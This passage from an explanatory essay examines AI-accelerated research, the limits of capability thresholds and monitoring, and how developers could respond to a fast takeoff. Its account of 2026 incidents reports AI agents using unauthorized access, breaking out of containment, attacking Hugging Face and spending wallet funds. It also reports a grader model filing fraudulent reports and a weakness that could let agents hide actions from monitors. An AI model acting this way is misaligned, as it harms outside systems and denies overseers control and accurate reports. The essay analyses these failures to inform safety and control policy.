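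Over the same period, Claude took over much more of the work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

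OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices.

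These figures don't contradict Anthropic's finding, because none of them measures how fast AI is improving.

### Why more work need not mean faster progress

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays counts the hours that agents run. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

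In the growth equation from the earlier section on estimates, λ = 0.5 means that progress rises with the square root of research labour. If an agent's workday were as valuable as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone and would progress roughly twice as fast. If an agent's workday were worth only a quarter of a person's, labour would rise by a factor of about 1.8 and progress would be roughly a third faster. Nobody has published a good estimate of what an agent's workday is worth, so the same 3.1 could mean that OpenAI has doubled its pace or hardly changed it.

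AI can also write code faster than people can review it. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review had become the constraint there. People can then finish only as many changes as they can review, however fast AI writes the code. Some of those will be changes that nobody would have bothered to make before.

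OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its measures of code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the new bottlenecks. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so agents may not be the only reason. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output.

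Anthropic's 26% is just as hard to translate into speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with most of the rest. If that help let people finish the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast, research would go twice as fast. The index therefore can't rule out a doubling, so Anthropic has to rely on its other evidence.

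There is much less evidence about s. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic published the index alongside two other measurements, which cover how it monitors its agents and how much computing power it uses for safety. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI was driving. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

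Monitoring seems to be one place where correction could fall behind. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work each week for another automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most urgent cases. People can't notice many failures at that rate, so the company depends on its automated reviewers to choose the right cases for them to check.

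### What it costs to wait for confirmation

A short burst of progress might come from one lucky discovery, so it is reasonable for a company to wait before declaring that research has accelerated. But the faster research is, the further AI advances during the wait. Suppose the pace doubles overnight, and the company requires it to stay doubled for three months before confirming the acceleration. By then, AI has made six months of progress at the old pace. If the company only then starts a correction that takes another six months, the correction is ready after nine months, when AI has made 18 months of progress at the old pace.

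OpenAI's threshold for speed involves a longer delay. If "several months" means three, a sudden fivefold acceleration produces 15 months of progress at the old pace before it meets the threshold. A gradual acceleration produces even more. If the pace climbs steadily to five times its old level over a year, then stays there for three months, AI will have made 51 months of progress by the end. OpenAI's staff would surely have noticed long before then, but this part of the threshold would not have required them to act.

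If Anthropic applies its definition literally to the previous 12 months, a sudden acceleration meets the threshold only after a delay. If progress suddenly becomes twice as fast, a whole year has to pass before those 12 months contain two years of progress. If it becomes ten times as fast, this takes only about 40 days, but in that time AI research advances as much as it previously did in just over 13 months.

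The data are also too coarse to reveal a doubling of the pace quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months. At twice that pace, it would rise by seven points in three months. But it rises only when a company releases a better model, so a six-week delay in a release would hide the whole difference. Testing unreleased models helps companies, but they too have only a few new models to compare in three months.

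Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration due to AI. Without that restriction, the 90% rise in pace that Epoch AI found after April 2024 might have seemed to nearly reach the threshold, even though the rise began when AI still added little to most researchers' output. To apply the threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which gets harder as fewer people work without it. Randomly giving some teams less AI labour, a version of the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, would provide better evidence than asking staff how much AI helps them.

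### When models outgrow the tests

Companies could instead watch for the abilities that would make an acceleration possible. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

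To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has fewer of these as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the same problem more widely: tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now become too easy within months.

Longer tasks are slow to build because somebody has to measure how long they take people. A task that takes a skilled person two months of full-time work takes two months to time. Anthropic's essay puts the doubling time of the horizon at roughly four months, so the horizon would grow by about 40% in that time. If the doublings came ten times faster, it would double five times, to 32 times its original length. Different people can work on different tasks at once, but adding people would not cut a two-month task to a week.

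METR's time horizon measurements stop being reliable at about 16 hours, which is a serious problem for one proposed reform. The LessWrong critic wants OpenAI to halt development when the time horizon passes two months, with an independent body deciding when that has happened. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, some 20 times METR's reliable limit. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models would get there about a year and a half after they reached 16 hours. The proposal would work only if evaluators could build and time much longer tasks by then.

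Better tests still wouldn't show whether research had accelerated. Anthropic says this of public benchmarks in general, and argues that evidence about the speed of AI development has to come from inside AI companies. A model could have a time horizon of two months and still speed up research very little if it had to wait for computing power or for people's decisions.

### Earlier warnings and wider margins

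The critic also objects to OpenAI's signs. The first requires AI that is already better at research than the best people, which the critic considers too late to act on. The second requires the fivefold acceleration to last for months. Both objections seem right. Google's ability threshold has much the same weakness as OpenAI's first sign, since a model able to replace any capability research team has probably already accelerated the company's research. A company could set an earlier threshold at a lower level of ability. For example, Anthropic could decide in advance what to do if a model scores 70% on its engineering test, below the 85% it associates with replacing its staff.

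Google already plans to use "alert thresholds" to identify when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress makes the remaining margin too small, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. This is better than a fixed schedule because Google can respond to the pace of progress, but the framework doesn't require it to make either change.

Anthropic has found such margins hard to keep. An early version of its policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. If "scale" means effective computing power, the margin would last about nine months at today's pace and much less once research accelerated. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that one set of tests hadn't been designed to provide this margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict with its methods how long any margin would last. It relied on rough predictions instead, and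 argued that this posed little risk while capability rose smoothly.

In the same update, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had finished its latest tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushing later ones, because careless testing can make a model look less capable than it is. The longer interval was reasonable in 2024, but six months between evaluations would be far too long in a fast takeoff.

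Testing a model during training, rather than waiting until release, can give results early enough to affect whether the model is used to develop its successor. Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, but a company can use a model for its own research long before that. Google also compares versions of a model as the model finishes later stages of training, and runs further tests if it finds a meaningful gain. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI went further and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

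### Who gets to see the evidence

So far the companies mostly measure themselves, often with their own AI. Anthropic used Claude to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

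Google has a fair reason for using its own information. When it tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its testers did. It doesn't expect outsiders to try harder than Google to speed up AI research, so its own rate of progress is good evidence. But a company that would face burdensome restrictions if it confirmed that research had sped up has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour.

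Outside evaluators could correct for this if they had access to the same evidence. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

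The details that would show how much AI has accelerated research may also show rivals how to do the same. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. But other experts can't check how METR weighed it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it all. OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. These reports would make the companies easier to compare if they agreed on what to measure.

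In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day as this judgment.

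## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of warning shots

Companies use thresholds and tests to find dangers before they cause harm. Researchers who expect continuous progress also count on real failures to reveal what the tests missed, and Shah expects people to see many problems in advance. But a failure works as a warning only if somebody notices it, the people in charge understand it, and they change what they do early enough for the change to work before far more capable systems arrive.

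In 2026, agents from several AI companies acted on outside systems without permission. In the most serious case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

### From the first signs to the second pause

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and began looking for answers on other organizations' systems. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

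California later sued OpenAI over the attack. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the state says about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack. The damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of hacking ability.

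| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents' activity causes an outage inside OpenAI, which repairs the service and resumes testing |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
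| August 18 | News of OpenAI's first training pause |
| August 28 | OpenAI lets its largest planned training run go ahead |
| September 20 | An agent escapes during a training run, and OpenAI pauses again |
| September 28 | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; OpenAI proposes safety cases for training |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to look for evidence that its safeguards worked.

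Twenty-three days after that run went ahead, an agent in a different training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, which puts its start on the day of the escape. California says the pause lasted five days, apparently because the state counts from OpenAI's announcement on September 25.

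GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the paused models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on why the company shelved it. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to proceed without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

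The complaint also cites Australian government websites. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, agents gained access on June 18, but the government learned of it only on September 10.

### Early signs with innocent explanations

OpenAI got its first warning roughly six weeks before the attack, when one of its teams saw the messages and the internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about the messages or realize how much they mattered. They closed the security holes they had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet by July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding.

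California describes another missed sign. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported that agents were searching for weaknesses in their test environment. OpenAI took this for part of the test, an easy mistake because the test asked agents to find weaknesses in software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several such signs in OpenAI's own technical report.

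Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. It published its disclosure three days before OpenAI's own alert, though it didn't yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

SiliconANGLE reports that, in a separate case, agents had been writing to a public wiki since May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network began reading the site on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. If those visitors were OpenAI staff, somebody at the company knew that agents were communicating through an outside website almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The public heard about the wiki only in September. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and had reported it in research publications.

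OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It later tried its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the monitors work, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve them.

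People discovered most of the failures only when they went back through old records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet on June 26 and spent money from it without permission, which OpenAI didn't find out until September.

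Continuous progress did produce failures before they became catastrophic, as its defenders expect. But a failure in a fairly weak system is easy to mistake for a bug, an outage or a test working as intended.

### The same delays at ten times the pace

Suppose all these events had taken the same number of days, but AI research had been running ten times faster. Nobody has shown that it ran anywhere near that fast in 2026, and some of the delays would be shorter in a real takeoff.

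| Delay | Days | Progress at the old pace, if research ran ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorized internet access (May 26) to the start of the attack | 46 | 1.3 years |
| Start of the attack to OpenAI connecting it with its agents | 9 | 3 months |
| That connection to news of the first pause | 29 | 10 months |
| That connection to the restart of the largest run | 39 | 13 months |
| Access in the Australian case to word reaching the government | 84 | 2.3 years |
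| Second escape to the resumption of training | 11 | 4 months |

The figures mean different things. While a company pauses training, its own models stop improving or improve more slowly, so the four months for the second pause are mostly progress that OpenAI would give up and its rivals could make. The 46 days before the attack are worse, because the company hadn't recognized the danger and so had no reason to stop. In the Australian case, the government didn't know during the 84 days that there was anything to check, so it couldn't check its systems or put pressure on OpenAI.

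The dates also show roughly how long one real correction cycle took. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and the company trusted its repairs enough to let its largest run go ahead on August 28, 94 days later. That is about half the six months assumed in the earlier examples. At today's pace, developers could complete seven such cycles during two years of progress. If the same progress took only 73 days, they would have to work about 30% faster to complete one.

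Even 94 days may be too low an estimate, because OpenAI mainly fixed its containment in that time, and the agents' habits had started earlier. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that scoring programs make cheating more likely when they fail to detect it and reward it anyway. Better containment doesn't remove a habit that training has rewarded, so developers have to find the faulty rewards, train again and check the result.

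### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI responded to the September escape with a pause and, on September 28, a proposal titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety arguments about AI could soon be as rigorous as those about aviation or nuclear power.

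*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), from the Chinese financial press, describes in detail how this would work. The developer has to explain how its training discourages misaligned behaviour and how it contains the model and monitors the run. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

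Some of the rules apply after training has started. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new security hole undermines the safety case, the developer must begin pausing every run that relied on that safety case. After a serious incident, the developer must look for the root cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

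The automatic pause addresses a weakness that showed up in September. In August, OpenAI had told staff to stop an activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. According to California, OpenAI's systems detected the September escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in. IBTimes UK notes that the allegations haven't been tested in court. If they are true, either the company hadn't classed the alert as severe enough or its staff missed the deadline.

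A requirement to argue for safety in advance also suits a fast takeoff better than a rule triggered by a failure. If the argument is delayed, training has to wait, rather than continuing until someone notices that something has gone wrong. Albanie similarly said that making a safety case could become the bottleneck on progress.

That strength would also make the rule hard to keep. If the case, the dissent and the review took three weeks, a company whose research ran ten times faster than before would give up about seven months of progress at the old pace each time. The people with a veto all work for that company. The case may also go out of date during the review, because the model changes as it trains.

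The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covers reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, either inside the company or by customers. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so a safety case limited to training might not have covered it, though it might have exposed the habits the agents brought to it. During a takeoff, the most important use of a model would be as a researcher inside the company, which the proposal doesn't cover either.

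### October to December

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and announced it on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had cut its training systems off from the live internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. This is a good example of AI speeding up a correction.

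Outside checks were less reassuring. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

Another failure occurred on October 6, five days after training resumed. Forlini reports that an AI model OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. Forlini mentions no harm to outside organizations, but the failure matters for anyone who plans to have AI check AI. In another of the disclosed cases, a model had gotten answers by bypassing a government website's restrictions, and a grader had marked some of those answers right and others wrong.

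Disclosure improved but remained incomplete. On September 16, OpenAI promised to report incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. By September 26, it had notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). But when California sued on November 16, the state said OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public. These cases were not necessarily successful attacks.

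The lawsuit shows how slowly public institutions act even when they want to. It was the first by any state over the attacks, but it came 119 days after OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, and the court still had to decide the case. If AI progress were ten times faster, those 119 days would bring as much progress as 3.3 years at the current pace. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the state had singled it out over a problem at every major AI company. Anthropic and Meta had found similar behaviour in their own systems.

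Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage, and monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. In November it also agreed to let Apollo Research, METR and two other organizations examine unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

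By December OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a plan to require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards at agreed levels of capability. OpenAI did not specify where the first level would be or how a developer would pass.

### Whether the response was fast enough

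An optimist can argue that OpenAI learned between July and September. Its alert in July came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, whereas in September its systems detected an escape within minutes, according to a complaint by California, which has no reason to flatter OpenAI. The public heard of a pause more than five weeks after the July attack, but only five days after the September escape. OpenAI then gave up releasing a model that many companies might have shipped.

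OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test when they ran with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT. If that result holds for other tasks, much of the danger in July came from leaving out safeguards that already existed. A company can add existing safeguards far faster than it can invent a new alignment method.

A pessimist can answer that the failures kept returning. Agents regained internet access as soon as OpenAI had repaired the service they had broken. Another agent got out less than a month after the first pause ended. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority more readily than the model before it, although OpenAI had said in August that it was already building its latest alignment work into the next generation of models. Mowshowitz praised the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but expected the problem to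 come back. He also thought the release cycle had become too fast, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

The pessimist is right that the problem recurred, but that doesn't show that the response achieved nothing. The September escape was much smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI contained it within hours. The recurrences suggest that developers need several corrections for a problem like this one, and a fast takeoff leaves time for few of them.

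Software can do most of the steps that got faster: detecting misconduct, searching for security holes and, increasingly, stopping a run. AI will probably speed these up further. Telling victims, investigating a company, verifying its repairs and deciding whether to accept a costly delay still took weeks or months, and more capable agents don't obviously shorten any of them. If a takeoff began with institutions as they were in 2026, the technical part of the response might keep up for a while, but most people outside the company would learn of each failure too late, after several more generations of models.

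A company's willingness to stop would then matter more than anything outsiders could do. OpenAI was willing to stop for 11 days at the 2026 pace of AI progress. If progress were ten times faster, a company would face more pressure to end such a pause early.

The incidents were also unusually easy to understand. OpenAI's agents wrote down what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorized. They caused an outage and left records that investigators could search months later. If a more capable system kept its intentions out of its written reasoning, as Yudkowsky feared, developers would have less to notice, however quickly they had learned to respond.

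## Plans to lengthen the time available

In 2026, 94 days passed between the first time OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without authorization and the time OpenAI had a repair it trusted. AI can speed up parts of such a response but not all of it, so some researchers who accept a fast takeoff conclude that developers must also slow AI progress.

In the earlier example, two years of progress at today's pace fit into 73 days. AI has cut the correction cycle to 36.5 days, so developers can make two corrections in that time. If they hold capability constant for another six months, they can make seven. To make seven in the original 73 days, they would have to finish each in under ten and a half days. No research method can achieve that if every cycle includes 30 days of waiting for people, but extra months would still allow more corrections.

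If a company stops alone, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. How much time developers can gain therefore depends on how far ahead they are, and on what companies and governments are willing to give up.

### Four plans for four levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, who wanted more time for AI researchers than Bowman's plan allows, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes four plans and a fifth case, E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The last column of the table applies the 36.5-day cycle to his lead times.

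| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained | What the time is for | Extra corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during a slow, controlled takeoff | 100 |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work | 10 to 30 |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff to AI | 1 to 7 |
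| D | A small team inside the company | Less than in Plan C | Getting research out of AI with limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff | 0 or 1 |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will | 0 |

In a handoff, people let AI systems take over the safety work and stop checking most of it themselves. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These estimates are one forecaster's judgements, and the differences between them don't come from time alone. If people were willing to wait ten years, they would probably also spend more on safety and guard their models better.

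Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of AI companies' staff and leaders. This can make sense even though Plan A is by far the safest. For example, a campaign with a 1% chance of turning a Plan E world into a Plan A world would lower the expected risk by about 0.7 percentage points, while an employee with a 20% chance of cutting the risk by 5 points at a company following Plan D would lower it by 1 point.

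Plan C works only if the leading company is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. A plan published by Redwood Research for an imaginary developer called Magma therefore recommends that Magma scale up its AI aggressively until AI speeds up its software research about threefold. During this period, Magma should devote most of its safety resources to preparation, including extreme security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. After that, it might aim for a long coordinated pause, among other outcomes. If several companies follow the advice to scale up, however, each will have a shorter lead, and the later steps will be harder to carry out.

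### Spending the months on defence

Ajeya Cotra proposes that once AI systems have automated AI research, developers should move much of their AI labour from improving AI to reducing its dangers. She explained the proposal to 80,000 Hours when she was a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She thinks that by default there might be only about 12 months between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that nobody can control. During those months, the AI systems would help align their successors, patch critical software before attackers find the holes, and develop defences against new pathogens. They might also help people negotiate and make better decisions.

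Cotra sees redirecting AI labour as a less all-or-nothing kind of pause. By default, nearly all of that labour goes into making more and better AI. A full pause cuts that share to zero, but a company can choose any share in between. She doesn't think redirection replaces a slowdown. If a clear warning sign showed that a 12-month takeoff was about to begin, she would vote to stretch it to ten years or more.

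She would rather advance slowly during those years than stop for ten years and then restart, because a restart could bring a jump, partly because of hardware. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, developers who stop for two years will have about 11 times as much computing power when they resume. Lengthening the takeoff also makes good use of existing AI. If the 73 days in the example become two years again, but AI still keeps the correction cycle at 36.5 days, developers can make 20 corrections, compared with only four today.

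Moving half of a company's capability labour to safety can slow capability research by less than half. Suppose 5% of the company's AI labour already goes to safety. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, as in an earlier example, the move slows capability research from 10 times today's pace to about 7 times, and the 73 days become 103. Safety research speeds up by a larger factor, because it now has over ten times as much labour. If the same rule applies to corrections, each one takes about 11 days instead of 36.5, and developers can make nine in the time available. But if 20 of the 36.5 days are waiting that AI can't shorten, they can make only four.

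The proposal also needs a recognizable window of at least about six months. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, it would be too late to redirect anything. AI might also become brilliant at AI research before it is much good at anything else, so developers would see the takeoff coming but have no useful help. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research looks like ordinary machine-learning research, but she is less confident about policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy. She also wants people to start early on defences that AI may not speed up much, such as stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment.

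Misaligned AI would be a problem for all of this work. Wiblin suggested that it matters most for alignment research, where people ask AI to fix itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wants to take over also has a reason to do bad work on biodefence, because better defences would make a takeover harder. She was still fairly optimistic that monitoring and other controls could get useful work out of early systems.

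She thought the most likely reason the plan would fail was that companies wouldn't carry it out. In their safety plans, companies say that AI will help, but not how much AI labour they will assign to safety. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might put the equivalent of only 100 people, or 0.1%, on safety. Anthropic's share was much higher in one week of July 2026, when, according to its figures, about 12% of the AI-driven part of its research computing power went to safety. But Anthropic could still cut that share when a rival gets close.

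Wiblin asked whether companies could agree to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra expected trouble with antitrust law. A legal requirement would be difficult because regulators would need enough technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. She preferred that companies report the share they use for safety and raise it steadily as AI improves, so that they don't have to reorganize everything at the last moment.

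Organizations outside the companies could buy AI labour for the same work, and Cotra thought Open Philanthropy might one day spend billions of dollars on it. But a company with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or charge more than a charity could pay. She suggested that a funder could own chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that its wealth would rise with the price of computing power.

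### Anthropic's case for being able to pause

By June 2026 the AI company Anthropic was making part of this argument itself. In *When AI builds itself*, it described three ways the coming years might go.

In the first scenario, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. Society would still have to adapt to today's AI, but it would have the most time to do so. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. Each person would get far more done, and progress would depend on the steps people still had to do.

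The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which only computing power and the search for better algorithms would limit progress. People would mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic says it is least certain about what would happen to alignment in this case. The models might solve alignment, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But the rare misalignment of today's models might grow with each generation, while people understood it less and less, until they lost control of the models.

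Anthropic adds that people might be unable to tell whether misbehavior was becoming more or less common with each generation of models. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If the rate doubles with each generation, it reaches about one in ten after ten generations, and if it halves, it falls to about one in ten million. After the first generation, though, the rates are two in 10,000 and one in 20,000, and testers would need tens of thousands of realistic tasks to tell them apart. If a new generation arrives every few weeks, they may not finish testing one before the next arrives.

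Anthropic concluded in an essay that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could catch up. Scientific American accurately reported this as a call to be ready to slow down, but Fortune (2026) overstated it by writing that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause.

Anthropic says a pause would work only if several well-funded developers in more than one country stopped under the same conditions and could check one another. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company leads.

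This is a strong objection to one company pausing alone, though its force depends on how close the rivals are. A company nine months ahead can stop for several months and still lead, which is the idea behind Greenblatt's Plan C. But if its lead is only one month, a rival will catch up before it can complete even one 36.5-day correction.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The June essay says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The decision now depends partly on Anthropic's rivals, whereas under the old pledge it depended only on the company's own safeguards. The change is consistent with the company's doubts about pausing alone, but it also supports Shah's view that such promises don't bind companies in practice.

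Other critics pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. The Miami Herald noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on June 1, three days before the essay appeared. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. Investors can take a warning that Claude may soon build its own successor as a sign of how capable Claude is, and until its rivals agree to stop too, Anthropic gives up nothing by promising to stop. The timing doesn't prove what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it is a good reason to want a pause that outsiders can check.

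### How to check that everyone has stopped

Verifying a pause is hard because, as Anthropic points out, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Faster research increases how much a developer can gain before it is caught. If inspectors need 30 days to discover that a developer has resumed, and its research runs ten times faster than today's, it will already have made ten months of progress at today's pace.

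The AI Futures Project gave the most detailed answer in a July 2026 scenario that is also called Plan A. Greenblatt is one of the forecasters behind it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the United States and China could limit AI without trusting each other.

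The two countries would begin with the chips. Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so governments could ensure that new ones go only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and sales records could help inspectors trace many of the others. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of all existing chips. Both sides would then move their chips to data centres that the other side could inspect, and use technology to monitor what the chips were doing.

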